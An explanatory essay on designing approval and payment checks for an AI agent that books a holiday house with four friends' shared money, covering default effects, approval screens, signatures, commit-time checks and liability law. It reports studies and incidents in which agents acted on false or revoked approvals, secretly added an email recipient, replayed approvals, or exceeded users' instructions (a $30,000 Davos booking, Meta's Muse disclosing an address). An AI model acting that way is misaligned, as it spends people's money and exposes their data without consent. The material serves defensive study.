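Doing nothing doesn't reliably express a settled wish, because enrollment depends heavily on whether a form signs people up unless they refuse or leaves them out unless they join. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Of those hired after the change, 86% were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it. Many of the automatically enrolled also kept the company's preset contribution and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

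On that comparison, the form would determine whether about 37 in every 100 employees ended up in the plan. Treating their inaction as a wish would imply that they wanted to join under one form and to stay out under the other.

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) examined a company that made new employees state whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan, with no default. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own initiative, so some of the people who hadn't joined under the sign-up system would have liked to.

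A default misleads less when it matches what most people want. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. When there was no default and they had to choose, 79% agreed. The opt-out result was therefore close to the result when people had to choose, though the question was hypothetical.

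Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 such comparisons, with 73,675 participants, in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. Changing the default shifted choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), roughly enough to raise an option's share from 50% to 75%. The effects varied widely, and some studies found none. They tended to be larger when people could take the default as a recommendation, and an agent's "I'll book" easily sounds like one.

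The average may be too high. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a larger collection of studies on "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, and found an average effect close to zero after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results. That collection included reminders, labels and other techniques as well as defaults, so it doesn't disprove the findings on retirement plans, where the differences are large and come from company records.

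None of these experiments involved friends in a chat, who have a few hours to answer and might mind disappointing each other. The evidence gives no reason to assume that a friend who lets the agent's deadline pass has thought about the house and wants it, or to read silence as a refusal. If 95% of friends would agree when asked, booking by default will match most people's wishes, as the opt-out question did, but the few who didn't want the house will lose €300 each.

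### When tacit approval is defensible

An agent can reasonably count silence as a yes if the group meets these conditions:

1. Every member has explicitly agreed beforehand that silence will count for this kind of purchase. Silence can't establish the rule, because that would assume the very thing in question.
2. The notice states the item, the dates, each member's share, the refund terms, and a deadline with its hour and time zone.
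3. Members have enough time to see the notice, and the agent has some sign that each of them did. An unread message doesn't start the clock.
4. One tap is enough to object, without a reason and without an audience, and a single objection stops the purchase. The agent checks for objections again just before it pays.
5. A member who objects afterwards can get the money back, or stands to lose very little.

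To meet conditions two to four, the agent could change its message to: "I'll book the lake house for July 10 to 17 at the flexible rate, which is €310 each with free cancellation until June 26. Tap 'stop' by 18:00 Berlin time tomorrow if you don't want this."

The fifth condition separates the two rates. For the non-refundable booking, even with a perfect notice, each silent friend has a 1% to 7% chance of objecting, and each one who objects loses €300. So the agent needs an explicit yes from everyone who will pay. The closest it can get to relying on silence is a promise like Petra's "count me in if you don't hear from me by six on Friday". She is deciding about her own money and one particular house, and she knows when she has to speak.

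The expected loss from the flexible booking is low enough to treat silence as approval. If an objector would lose only about €5 worth of effort, a silent friend's expected loss is 17 cents, far less than the burden of another message. But the friends must first agree to the silence rule, and they haven't yet.

The agent can safely treat silence as approval for the flexible booking only until June 26. After that, a silent friend's expected loss rises from 17 cents to nearly €11, and the booking no longer meets the fifth condition. The agent therefore needs explicit answers before the deadline, by private message or phone if friends don't reply in the chat.

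Suppose Ines, Jonas and Petra have confirmed by June 24, and Tom hasn't replied to anything. If the agent keeps the house, it spends Tom's €310 without his answer, and if it cancels because he is silent, the other three lose a holiday they want. They can avoid both by agreeing to cover Tom's share if he turns out not to want the house. Each would risk €103, and at a 3.5% chance that he objects, the promise costs each about €3.60 on average. If they won't make that promise, the agent should cancel before the deadline, because Tom hasn't approved a non-refundable booking. The friends could also choose between these outcomes in March, when they approve the flexible rate and Tom is still answering his messages.

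## Collecting approvals and buying exactly what was approved

The four friends haven't agreed on an approval rule, such as counting silence as a yes, so the agent needs an explicit yes from each of them before it pays for the house. It proposes the flexible rate of €1,240. Before the payment goes through, Tom may misread the request, Ines may answer for everyone, Petra may change her mind, or the owner may raise the price.

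### Writing the request

The agent could send each friend this message:

> Lake house, July 10 to 17, four people. The seller is the owner, Karin Lindner, and the booking will be in Ines's name.
>
> The total is €1,240 including cleaning, due in full on booking. Your share is €310.
>
> The group can cancel for a full refund until June 26 at 23:59 Berlin time. After that it loses the whole amount. I'll ask you again before then.
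>
> Please answer by 18:00 Berlin time on March 12. If I don't have a yes from all four of you by then, I won't book. Your yes is valid until the end of March 13, and you can withdraw it until I pay.
>
> Buttons: Approve €310 / Refuse / Ask a question

The button shows the reader's own share because that is the amount she could lose. It matters to Ines that the booking is in her name, because the owner will come to her if a window is broken.

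The message doesn't praise the house or tell anyone to hurry. The prompts in Yan's study of permission rules also described each action without recommending it. If the owner has promised to keep the house free until March 13, the agent can mention that as a fact.

An accurate request can still mislead if it omits earlier purchases, because the new purchase and the earlier ones may together exceed someone's limit. Suppose Petra has told the agent that she can spend €350 on the whole holiday. The group has already booked ferry tickets for €96 and a hire car for €190, so the house would bring each friend's total to €381.50. A request that mentions only her €310 share of the house would look affordable, even though approving it would put her over her limit.

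Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied how people judge requests of this kind. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps earlier, the agent copied raw invoice rows into the file it is now asking to attach. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request itself looks harmless.

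Eighty volunteers each judged 12 proposals, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each person used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
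| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, and the difference in harmful approvals between them could be due to chance. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Only 20 people used each screen, and half of what they saw was harmful, so they may have been more alert than friends reading their third request of the day.

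For Petra, the agent should add a private line: "With the ferry and the car, your total would be €381.50. You asked to stay under €350." This repeats her own limit and gives the combined effect, as the fourth screen did.

Even with that screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful proposals. If four friends made that mistake independently, all four would approve the same bad booking 0.3% of the time, compared with 9% with the short description. But one misleading line could fool all four, as the false display at Bybit fooled every signer.

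People also stop reading vague requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found approval prompts in 31 of them that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. It concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

### Who fills in the details

An agent can describe its own action wrongly, by mistake or because someone has manipulated it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested how much this matters when language models act as approvers, which some products already allow. Fifteen models judged 23 harmful actions and 11 harmless ones. They refused 30% of the harmful actions when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when ordinary software built the request from the action's actual data.

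In one case, the agent emailed a report to the right person and secretly copied in a stranger. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description, which left out the stranger, and refused it when shown the version with the full list of recipients.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless actions when they saw the actual data. Most of these refusals were due to placeholder text in the test material, and without those refusals the figure would be about 2%. The study shows that a careful reader can't catch a detail that the request leaves out. No people took part, so it doesn't measure how carefully Petra reads.

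For the house, ordinary software should copy the dates, price and refund terms from the owner's booking page into the message. The agent can add a comment in a separate box labeled as the agent's.

### Getting each answer first-hand

Ines replies, "Everyone's fine with it, go ahead." Her report is some evidence that Jonas, Petra and Tom agree, but none of them has approved anything.

Some models will act on an unsigned claim that an action was approved. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with such claims about actions like reimbursing an expense. When the claim was false, Llama 4 Maverick chose to act in 98.3% of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 50%, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The models couldn't check whether the claims were true, so these figures measure how readily they rely on a claim.

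An agent can also get confirmation from the wrong person. Kodathala and colleagues describe a two-week security exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner.

The agent should accept a friend's yes only from that friend, through their own account and in answer to the request. A phone call can also count, if the agent calls Tom on a number he gave it himself and reads him the whole message. If Petra wants Jonas to answer for her, she has to tell the agent herself.

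The agent should not count a question as a yes or a no. If Tom asks whether the house has parking, the agent should send the answer to all four people, because someone else may care about it. If the answer changes the offer, for instance because parking costs extra, the agent should send everyone a new approval request.

The agent also shouldn't keep asking until somebody gives in. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who sometimes misses things and an attacker who keeps sending requests. The attacker always succeeded when nothing limited the requests, and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when software capped the number of requests and locked out the sender after repeated refusals. The simulation used an assumed error rate for the approver, so the exact success rates mean little for real people. For the friends, a refusal should close the request unless something relevant changes,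 such as the price.

### Tying each answer to one offer

On March 11, the agent's records look like this:

| Friend | What the agent has received | Does it count for the €1,240 offer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | "Book it", before the request | No, because she didn't say which rate she meant |
| Jonas | "Approve €310", from his own account | Yes |
| Petra | "Approve €310", after seeing her total for the holiday | Yes |
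| Tom | "Everyone's fine with it", from Ines | No |

Ines has to press the button like everyone else. Each entry should include the friend's account, the time, the expiry date and a hash of the offer, like the one in an Agent Payments Protocol mandate. The hash should cover the seller, the house, the dates, the total and the refund terms.

European payment rules use a narrower version of this idea. Kodathala and colleagues explain that for remote payments, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval becomes invalid if either changes. That would stop the agent from paying someone else, but it wouldn't catch a booking moved from the second week of July to the third at the same price. In their simulation, 20% of attacks got through when the request showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% when it showed every detail.

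Many developer tools don't firmly tie an approval to the action that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one partly passed, and four allowed the action to be changed after approval.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security notices about three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it changed, such as when a script was rewritten. Thirteen of the notices concern a single product, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

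### Which signatures are enough

A log entry is only as reliable as the software that writes it. For stronger evidence, the friends can sign the offer's fingerprint on their phones, as the owners of a multi-signature wallet do. The payment tool can then check the signatures itself instead of relying on the agent.

Zhu and colleagues describe such a check formally. A policy lists the *qualified signer sets*, the groups whose joint signatures are enough. If all four friends must approve, there is only one such set. If any three are enough, there are four sets, one for each friend who could be missing. For the club's hall, every set of 21 members that includes the treasurer would qualify. The tool accepts a proof π when

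$$\text{Bind}(\pi) \;\wedge\; \text{Fresh}(\pi) \;\wedge\; \exists\, Q \in \mathcal{Q} : Q \subseteq S(\pi)$$

*Bind* requires the signatures to cover this payment and this version of the offer, and *Fresh* requires that they haven't expired. *S*(π) is the set of people whose signatures are genuine, so Jonas counts once even if he signs twice. 𝒬 is the list of qualified sets, and at least one qualified set *Q* must lie entirely within *S*(π).

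The size of the smallest qualified set is the minimum number of signers an attacker must control to get a false claim past the check. Zhu and colleagues call this number the *authority cut*. It is four if all four friends must sign, three if any three are enough, and one if Ines can sign alone. The count is only accurate if nobody shares a key and honest people don't sign false claims.

In experiments from October 2026, Zhu and colleagues gave four models 48 invented tasks, each with an action that needed a valid proof. When the proof was invalid, Llama still requested the action in 54.2% of trials, Nemotron in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The tool blocked all of these requests.

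The zero follows from the design, because the tool is ordinary code that rejects every invalid proof. The models' own rates are more informative because they show the risk of relying on the model to refuse. After each of 257 refusals, Zhu and colleagues told the model the true state of affairs, and it chose a safe next step every time.

The check only helps if every route to the money goes through it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures this by looking for the smallest group of people and programs that can bring about an outcome by any route. In its example, that group has one member if a case handler at a bank can pay a client directly, and two if a reviewer must approve the payment. Giving a second handler direct access would add another way to pay without the reviewer.

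They found a similar gap in OpenCode, a coding agent. Its planning mode restricts the usual way of editing files, but the agent could still reach every outcome possible in its normal mode, partly by running commands. Likewise, requiring four signatures on the travel fund achieves little if the agent can open a browser and pay with Ines's saved card. The friends should remove the card or require the same check before the agent can use it.

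### A valid approval of a false claim

A proof can pass every check even when the claim behind it is false. In a separate test with Llama, Zhu and colleagues let dishonest signers vouch for a false claim. The payment went through every time there were enough of them to form a qualified set, and never when there were fewer. Llama was the only model to pass the behavioural checks for this test, so the result doesn't show how other models would act. But whichever model is used, the tool can check who signed but not whether the claim is true.

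The friends could approve a false claim even if everyone in the group is honest. If the listing is fake, or the request says four bedrooms when the house has three, all their signatures are genuine but the payment is still a mistake. At least one friend should open the listing herself and look up the owner somewhere other than the listing.

### Checking again just before paying

Suppose Ines approves on March 11 and Tom on March 12 at 17:50, which completes the set of four approvals. The agent reads them, opens the owner's checkout page and starts filling in the form. At 17:55 Petra learns that she can't take leave in July, and she withdraws. At 18:00 the agent is ready to pay, but its list still includes Petra's approval.

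Santos-Grueiro, whose paper dates from July 2026, proposes *commit-time authorization* for such cases. The service that carries out an action must find at least one complete, current justification for that exact action at the moment it takes effect. For the house, a complete justification has five parts:

| Part | What must be true at the moment of payment |
|---|---|
| Live approval | None of the four has withdrawn, and no approval has expired |
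| Current facts | The price, dates and refund terms are still the ones they approved |
| Finished steps | The owner has confirmed that the house is free |
| Exact match | The payment goes to this owner, for this amount and this booking |
| Permitted route | The money leaves through the travel fund's payment tool, and nobody has suspended it |

Agents often skip this check. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks in which a permission or another relevant fact changed while the agent was working, twice for each task. The instructions allowed the agent to act only if the approval still held. The table shows how often each model finished the task anyway, without valid authority:

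| Model | No signal of the change | Notice of the change | A tool for looking up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests. Without a signal, the models had no way to detect some of the changes. A status tool made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. A notice helped every model, but 12 of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the action before the notice could arrive.

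The agent should therefore get a message when Petra withdraws approval, and the payment tool should still check for withdrawn approvals itself. Santos-Grueiro's protected services checked at the moment of action and let no unauthorised action through.

Tests of agents can miss actions taken after permission was withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and withdrew it just before the agent made a change such as a return or cancellation. Four models made the change in all 12 runs without the protective check. The benchmark's scorer still gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

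### If the price rises by €15

Now suppose nobody withdraws, but the checkout page shows €1,255 instead of €1,240. The fingerprint no longer matches, so the agent must not pay. It can ask the owner to honour the old price. If she refuses, the agent sends a new request that all four people have to answer: "The total has risen from €1,240 to €1,255, so your share is now €313.75. Nothing else has changed."

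The agent has to keep the two rounds of answers separate. Say Ines, Jonas and Petra approve €1,255, and Tom hasn't replied yet, but his approval of €1,240 is valid until the end of March 13. An agent that checks only that each friend has a valid approval and that the price is current would pay, even though only three friends have approved €1,255 and the offer that all four approved no longer exists.

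Santos-Grueiro calls this mistake *evidence pooling* and prevents it by requiring every part of a justification to name the same request. The rule also helps the group, because if the owner goes back to €1,240 before the approvals expire and nobody has withdrawn, the four original answers still cover the booking.

Asking everyone again would cost about €28 on the earlier figures if the answers take a day, which is a lot for such a small rise. The friends can avoid this by approving a ceiling at the start: "Your yes also covers a total of up to €1,260, or €315 each, if nothing else changes." The agent could then pay €1,255 and tell everyone about the difference.

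The ceiling has to stay fixed at €1,260. If the agent allowed €20 above each new price, the cost could keep rising. The agent also shouldn't reveal the ceiling to the owner, who might charge exactly that. And it can't assume a ceiling the friends haven't approved, however small the rise. The agent should be just as careful with a lower price, since a €15 discount may come with a no-refund condition.

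### Reservations that expire

Even a check at the last second leaves a gap when different systems hold the approvals and the money. Petra can withdraw in the chat after the agent has checked there but before the wallet pays. Santos-Grueiro closes most of this gap with a single-use reservation, which has nothing to do with a hold on the house. For the friends it would work like this:

1. Just before payment, the service that stores the approvals checks them again. It issues a reservation for this exact payment, with an expiry time and a serial number.
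2. The wallet checks that the payment matches the reservation, that the reservation hasn't expired, and that nobody has used its serial number before.
3. The wallet marks the number as used and releases the money in one indivisible step.

If Petra withdraws before step 1, the service issues no reservation. If she withdraws later, the wallet can still pay until the reservation expires. Blocking payment as soon as she withdraws would require a reservation that the service can cancel, or closer coordination between the service and the wallet.

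A short expiry protects Petra better but may run out before the payment finishes. Santos-Grueiro measured this on two cloud machines, with sixteen clients working simultaneously on separate items. With a 100-millisecond expiry, 96.75% of the actions finished in time, and with 300 milliseconds all of them did. A checkout on a holiday website may take a minute, and a withdrawal during that minute may come too late.

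The agent should tell Petra if that happens. The group can still cancel at the flexible rate, but a non-refundable payment would be final, so the agent should finish every slow part of the checkout before it asks for the reservation.

### Paying once and telling everyone

One approval should lead to one payment. In five of the approval mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues audited, an approval worked only once in normal use, but restoring an earlier saved state let it trigger the action again. A group's agent could do this by accident if it paid for the house, crashed, restarted from a backup made before the payment, found four valid approvals and paid another €1,240. The wallet should therefore record that the group has used its approval, because restarting the agent can't erase a record kept there.

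If the owner's website stops responding during payment, the agent should check the website for a booking and the fund for a charge before trying again. If it still can't tell whether the payment went through, it should ask the owner.

After paying, the agent tells all four friends what it paid, to whom and for which dates. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about whether an agent's action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The friends' message can cover all three:

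> I've booked the lake house for July 10 to 17 and paid Karin Lindner €1,240 from the travel fund, which is €310 each. All four of you approved this offer, and you can see your own answer and its time here. You can cancel for a full refund by telling me before June 26.

The agent should tell everyone whether it paid and, if it didn't, why. Otherwise, Jonas may buy his train ticket when nobody has booked the house. The agent should message each friend separately, which also helps reveal a false yes quickly. If Tom reads that he approved a house he has never heard of, he can say so while cancelling is still free.

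## When a purchase lacked approval: who bears the cost

Suppose the agent had treated Ines's "book it" as enough and paid €1,200 for the house at the non-refundable rate. Jonas and Tom see the confirmation and are happy with it. Petra can't take leave in July and never approved anything, so €300 of that went on a place nobody will use. Petra, Ines, the bank or the company behind the agent could bear that loss, and different rules apply between each pair of them.

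### Two reported cases

Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a start-up in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured a slot for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* cites the New York Times for this story and doesn't report whether he had to pay. Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, which provided the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions, and advised against using these systems for shopping yet.

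The other case involved a smaller sum. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings, including a keyboard priced at CA$15, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm and at 9:27 received an automatic "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

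Robb's screenshots don't show why the agent acted as it did. According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), he later learned that he had given Muse an "always allow" permission when he connected it to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had expected Muse to check with him anyway. For another item, Muse suggested he would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error but did not comment further.

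Meta says Muse asks before sending messages as well as before buying things. Mint attributes the incident to a gap between permission for a task and approval of each action within it. Ines may have made the same assumption as Robb and typed "book it" expecting the agent to check with the others. An agent with lasting access to the fund wouldn't necessarily do so.

Neither case involved a group's money. Heyneman gave the instruction and faced the bill himself, so he could dispute it only with the event and the software company, while the friends may also have to argue with each other.

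### The payer and the bank

In the United States, the rules depend on how the agent pays. Debit cards and electronic transfers from a consumer's account fall under Regulation E. If a consumer gives somebody the means to pay, the law presumes that the person's transfers are authorised, even when they go beyond what the consumer intended. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a summary by the law firm Goodwin, applies this rule to AI agents too. The consumer can stop further liability by notifying her bank that she has withdrawn permission. Telling the agent or disconnecting it isn't enough.

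Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. But a charge counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The cardholder can still dispute a purchase that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. In practice the merchant bears the loss if she wins. Goodwin warns that buyers who merely regret an agent's purchase have an incentive to present it as a failed delivery.

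Petra's missing approval doesn't give Ines grounds for a dispute of this kind, because the owner is offering what the agent booked. Ines would have grounds if the house had three bedrooms instead of the advertised four.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, covers commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. If a bank and its customer agree on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The club could face this rule if its agent used the treasurer's login to wire a deposit. A customer can shift the loss to the bank by proving that the order didn't come from someone it had entrusted with such payments or given access to its systems, but this is little help to a club that connected the agent itself.

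The law firm Goodwin calls this side of the law "largely settled", though that is its own interpretation and not a court ruling. But CBA, an American bank trade association, held a symposium with banks, merchants, technology companies and consumer advocates, and concluded that existing consumer rules have an "uncertain application" to payments by agents. One reason for doubt is that the exception in Regulation E concerns a "person" to whom the consumer has given access. A program isn't a person, but the company running it is, and a court could reasonably treat that company as the person with access.

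Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive of 2015, which the EU is replacing, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with her bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to cover up to €50 of the loss if somebody misused her card or login, and all of it if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent in protecting them. The bank must prove that it authenticated the payment correctly, and its record that somebody used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The United Kingdom kept nearly the same rules in its Payment Services Regulations 2017, with a limit of £35.

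This sounds better for Ines than the American rule, and it may be if she never approved the payment in any form. But if she confirmed the €1,200 with her fingerprint, she consented, even if she thought the booking was refundable. If she had given the agent her card details and password, the bank could argue that she was grossly negligent. The directive has no rule on how to treat an agent that has permission to pay but exceeds its limits.

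A separate European rule covers payments that a seller starts, such as a car-hire firm charging a card after the rental. The payer can ask for a refund within eight weeks if she hadn't approved an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. If the friends expected to pay about €190 for the car and the firm took €450, this rule could help them.

None of these rules makes the bank ask whether Petra agreed to a payment on Ines's card.

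### The payer and the agent's provider

Ines could instead complain to the company that runs the agent. Goodwin considers this the main unsettled question in American law. No statute specifies who bears the loss when an agent goes beyond its user's instructions, so courts would apply general principles case by case, looking at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

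The hard cases involve conditions that nobody stated. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as requested but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, notes that an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" could book a far more expensive room than the user expected.

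For the house, Ines could argue that an agent should always ask before choosing a non-refundable rate when a refundable one costs €10 more per person. The provider could answer that she saw both rates and told the agent to book, and that it picked the cheaper one. Her argument seems stronger, because the agent could have settled which rate she meant with one question. But the provider's terms may limit what she can recover, and a court might not agree with her.

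Card networks have begun to set rules for these companies. Goodwin reports that Visa requires a provider of agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce the limits the user set and keep records. A provider that follows the rules avoids the network's fines, but its customers can still bring claims against it.

Some companies offer cover voluntarily. American Express announced a service for purchases through specified AI agents that "will protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error", CBS News reports. Misreading July 10 as June 10 would be an error, but if the agent did what the cardholder told it to do and her friends object, the company could well decide that it made none. The service would also protect the cardholder, so Petra would benefit only if Ines passed the refund on.

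### Whether Petra owes a share

If the booking is in Ines's name, the owner can hold her to it. Between the friends, Petra starts out owing nothing, because she promised nothing and gave nobody authority to promise for her. In the English case *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance* (1886), a man paid a premium that kept an insurance policy alive, then tried to recover the money from the policy and lost. Lord Justice Bowen wrote, "Liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs."

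German law makes it a little easier for someone who looks after another person's affairs without being asked to recover her expenses. She can do so if the act suited that person's interests and actual or presumed wishes (section 683 of the Civil Code). But she must tell the other person as soon as she can, and wait for a decision unless delay would be dangerous (section 681). Ines could have reached Petra in the chat, so she would struggle to rely on this rule.

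Petra can change her position by accepting the booking afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. It gives an unauthorised act the same effect as if she had authorised it from the start. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, she can ratify in words, or through conduct that justifies the assumption that she consents. Two limits protect her:

- She must know the material facts. If she says "great, see you there" believing that the house is refundable, she isn't bound once she learns that it isn't.
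- She must accept or reject the whole transaction. She can't take the room and reject the price, though her friends can agree to charge her less.

If she spends the week in the house knowing that her share is €300, she very probably ratifies the booking. Even if she doesn't, a court could make her pay for what she chose to use. Her January payment into the travel fund isn't ratification, because she made it before this booking existed.

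The effect of silence is less clear. American courts may treat a failure to object as consent when a reasonable person would have spoken up. In Germany, if the other party to a contract asks the person supposedly bound whether she ratifies it and she doesn't answer within two weeks, her silence counts as a refusal (section 177). Petra should therefore object as soon as she sees the confirmation, and the agent should ask her directly.

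Petra's acceptance may still give the owner no claim against her. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), a corn merchant had permission to buy wheat for himself and another firm up to a certain price. He agreed to a higher price and bought in his own name without mentioning the firm. The firm approved the purchase the next day but later refused to take the wheat. The House of Lords held that the seller couldn't sue the firm, because nobody can ratify a contract that the buyer didn't claim to make on their behalf. Likewise, if the agent booked in Ines's name and never mentioned a group, the owner can pursue only Ines. If Petra promised to pay Ines €300 for a place in the house, that is a separate agreement between the two of them.

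### Dividing the €300

Jonas and Tom have now each approved paying €300, but neither has approved paying any of Petra's share. The table shows what each person would pay under different arrangements. In the last two, a fifth friend, Mira, takes the place for €200.

| Arrangement | Ines | Jonas | Tom | Petra | Mira |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four split the loss | €375 | €375 | €375 | €75 | – |
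| The three who go split it | €400 | €400 | €400 | €0 | – |
| Ines bears it | €600 | €300 | €300 | €0 | – |
| Mira pays €200, and Ines bears the rest | €400 | €300 | €300 | €0 | €200 |
| Mira pays €200, and the three split the rest | €333 | €333 | €333 | €0 | €200 |

If all four split the loss equally, Petra pays €75 for a house she never agreed to and won't use. The three who go could reasonably share the loss among themselves, since they get the holiday. But if each values the stay at €350, as before, paying €400 leaves them each €50 worse off than if they had stayed at home.

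The person who instructs the agent, here Ines, has the strongest reason to ask first if she alone bears the loss. On the earlier figures, she gains €50 from the stay, and each of her three friends has a 5% chance of objecting. If she has to cover every objector's share, booking without asking costs her €45 on average and leaves her with €5. If all four split such losses equally, it costs her €11.25 and leaves her with €38.75. Asking first leaves her with about €37, assuming a 10% chance that someone else takes the house, no booking if a friend refuses, and a €2 allowance for the attention the question takes. So with an equal split, Ines does slightly better by not asking.

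The drawback is that few people will organise a holiday if a two-word message can cost them €600. The charge is fair if Ines knew that the agent would pay at once, or told it not to check with the others. If she reasonably expected it to ask, the mistake is more the agent's than hers, and the friends who chose to connect it to their fund have a reason to share the loss and claim it from the provider. The best argument for making Petra pay something is that she also agreed to connect the agent, though a group that relied on this argument should have said so beforehand.

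Reselling the place reduces the loss, whoever bears it. If Mira pays at least €150, the three who go can split the rest and be no worse off than if they had stayed at home. The three would have to agree to share the house with her, and the owner's terms may restrict changes of guest. If Petra objected to the price and not the dates, she might be the best buyer. Her friends would pay the same whether the €200 came from her or from Mira.

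Plane tickets are harder to pass on. Airlines often refuse to change the name, so the grandmother may lose the whole $250 when one cousin drops out after the first day. But a traveller can transfer a package holiday sold in the EU to somebody else by giving the organiser reasonable notice (seven days is always enough) and paying the actual cost of the change.

### The records that settle a dispute

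In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the agent company's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show a charge. All three sets of records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

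Luitel proposes a reference number for each task, which every company involved would store with its own records. The agent's provider would sign a record linking the number to the user's account, the agent and the limits the user approved. The shop would check those limits before taking the order. Google's payment protocol already provides some of this evidence, but it doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its records.

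For the house, the useful evidence differs from one dispute to the next:

| Dispute | What decides it | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Ines and her bank | Whether she gave the agent access or consented to the payment, and when she withdrew that permission | Login and card permissions, the payment confirmation, and her notice to the bank |
| Ines and the agent's provider | Whether the agent exceeded its instructions | Her exact words, the limits on file, the agent's log, and a copy of the booking page with its refund terms |
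| Ines and Petra | Whether Petra approved the booking, accepted it later or used it | Each friend's answer to the offer, when Petra learned of the booking, and her reply |
| The friends and a replacement guest | How much of the loss remains | Messages offering the place, the price received and the owner's consent |

Luitel's signed record identifies one user, as a mandate in Google's protocol does, so in the friends' case it would prove only that Ines wanted the house.

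### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require some of these records. Its full title is the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (S. 5051; U.S. Congress, 2026). Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, after releasing a discussion draft in June. It is pending before the Senate's commerce committee (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

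The bill mainly concerns access. Large platforms would have to give other companies' agents access on the same terms as the users they act for. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, sees independent agents as a possible counterweight to the platforms' power. In return, agents would have to follow the user's instructions and expectations, avoid foreseeable harm and keep auditable records in real time, and users couldn't sign away these duties. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) said the aim is for agents with access to email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like" way, putting the user's interests first. The Federal Trade Commission would register providers and could penalise those that broke the rules.

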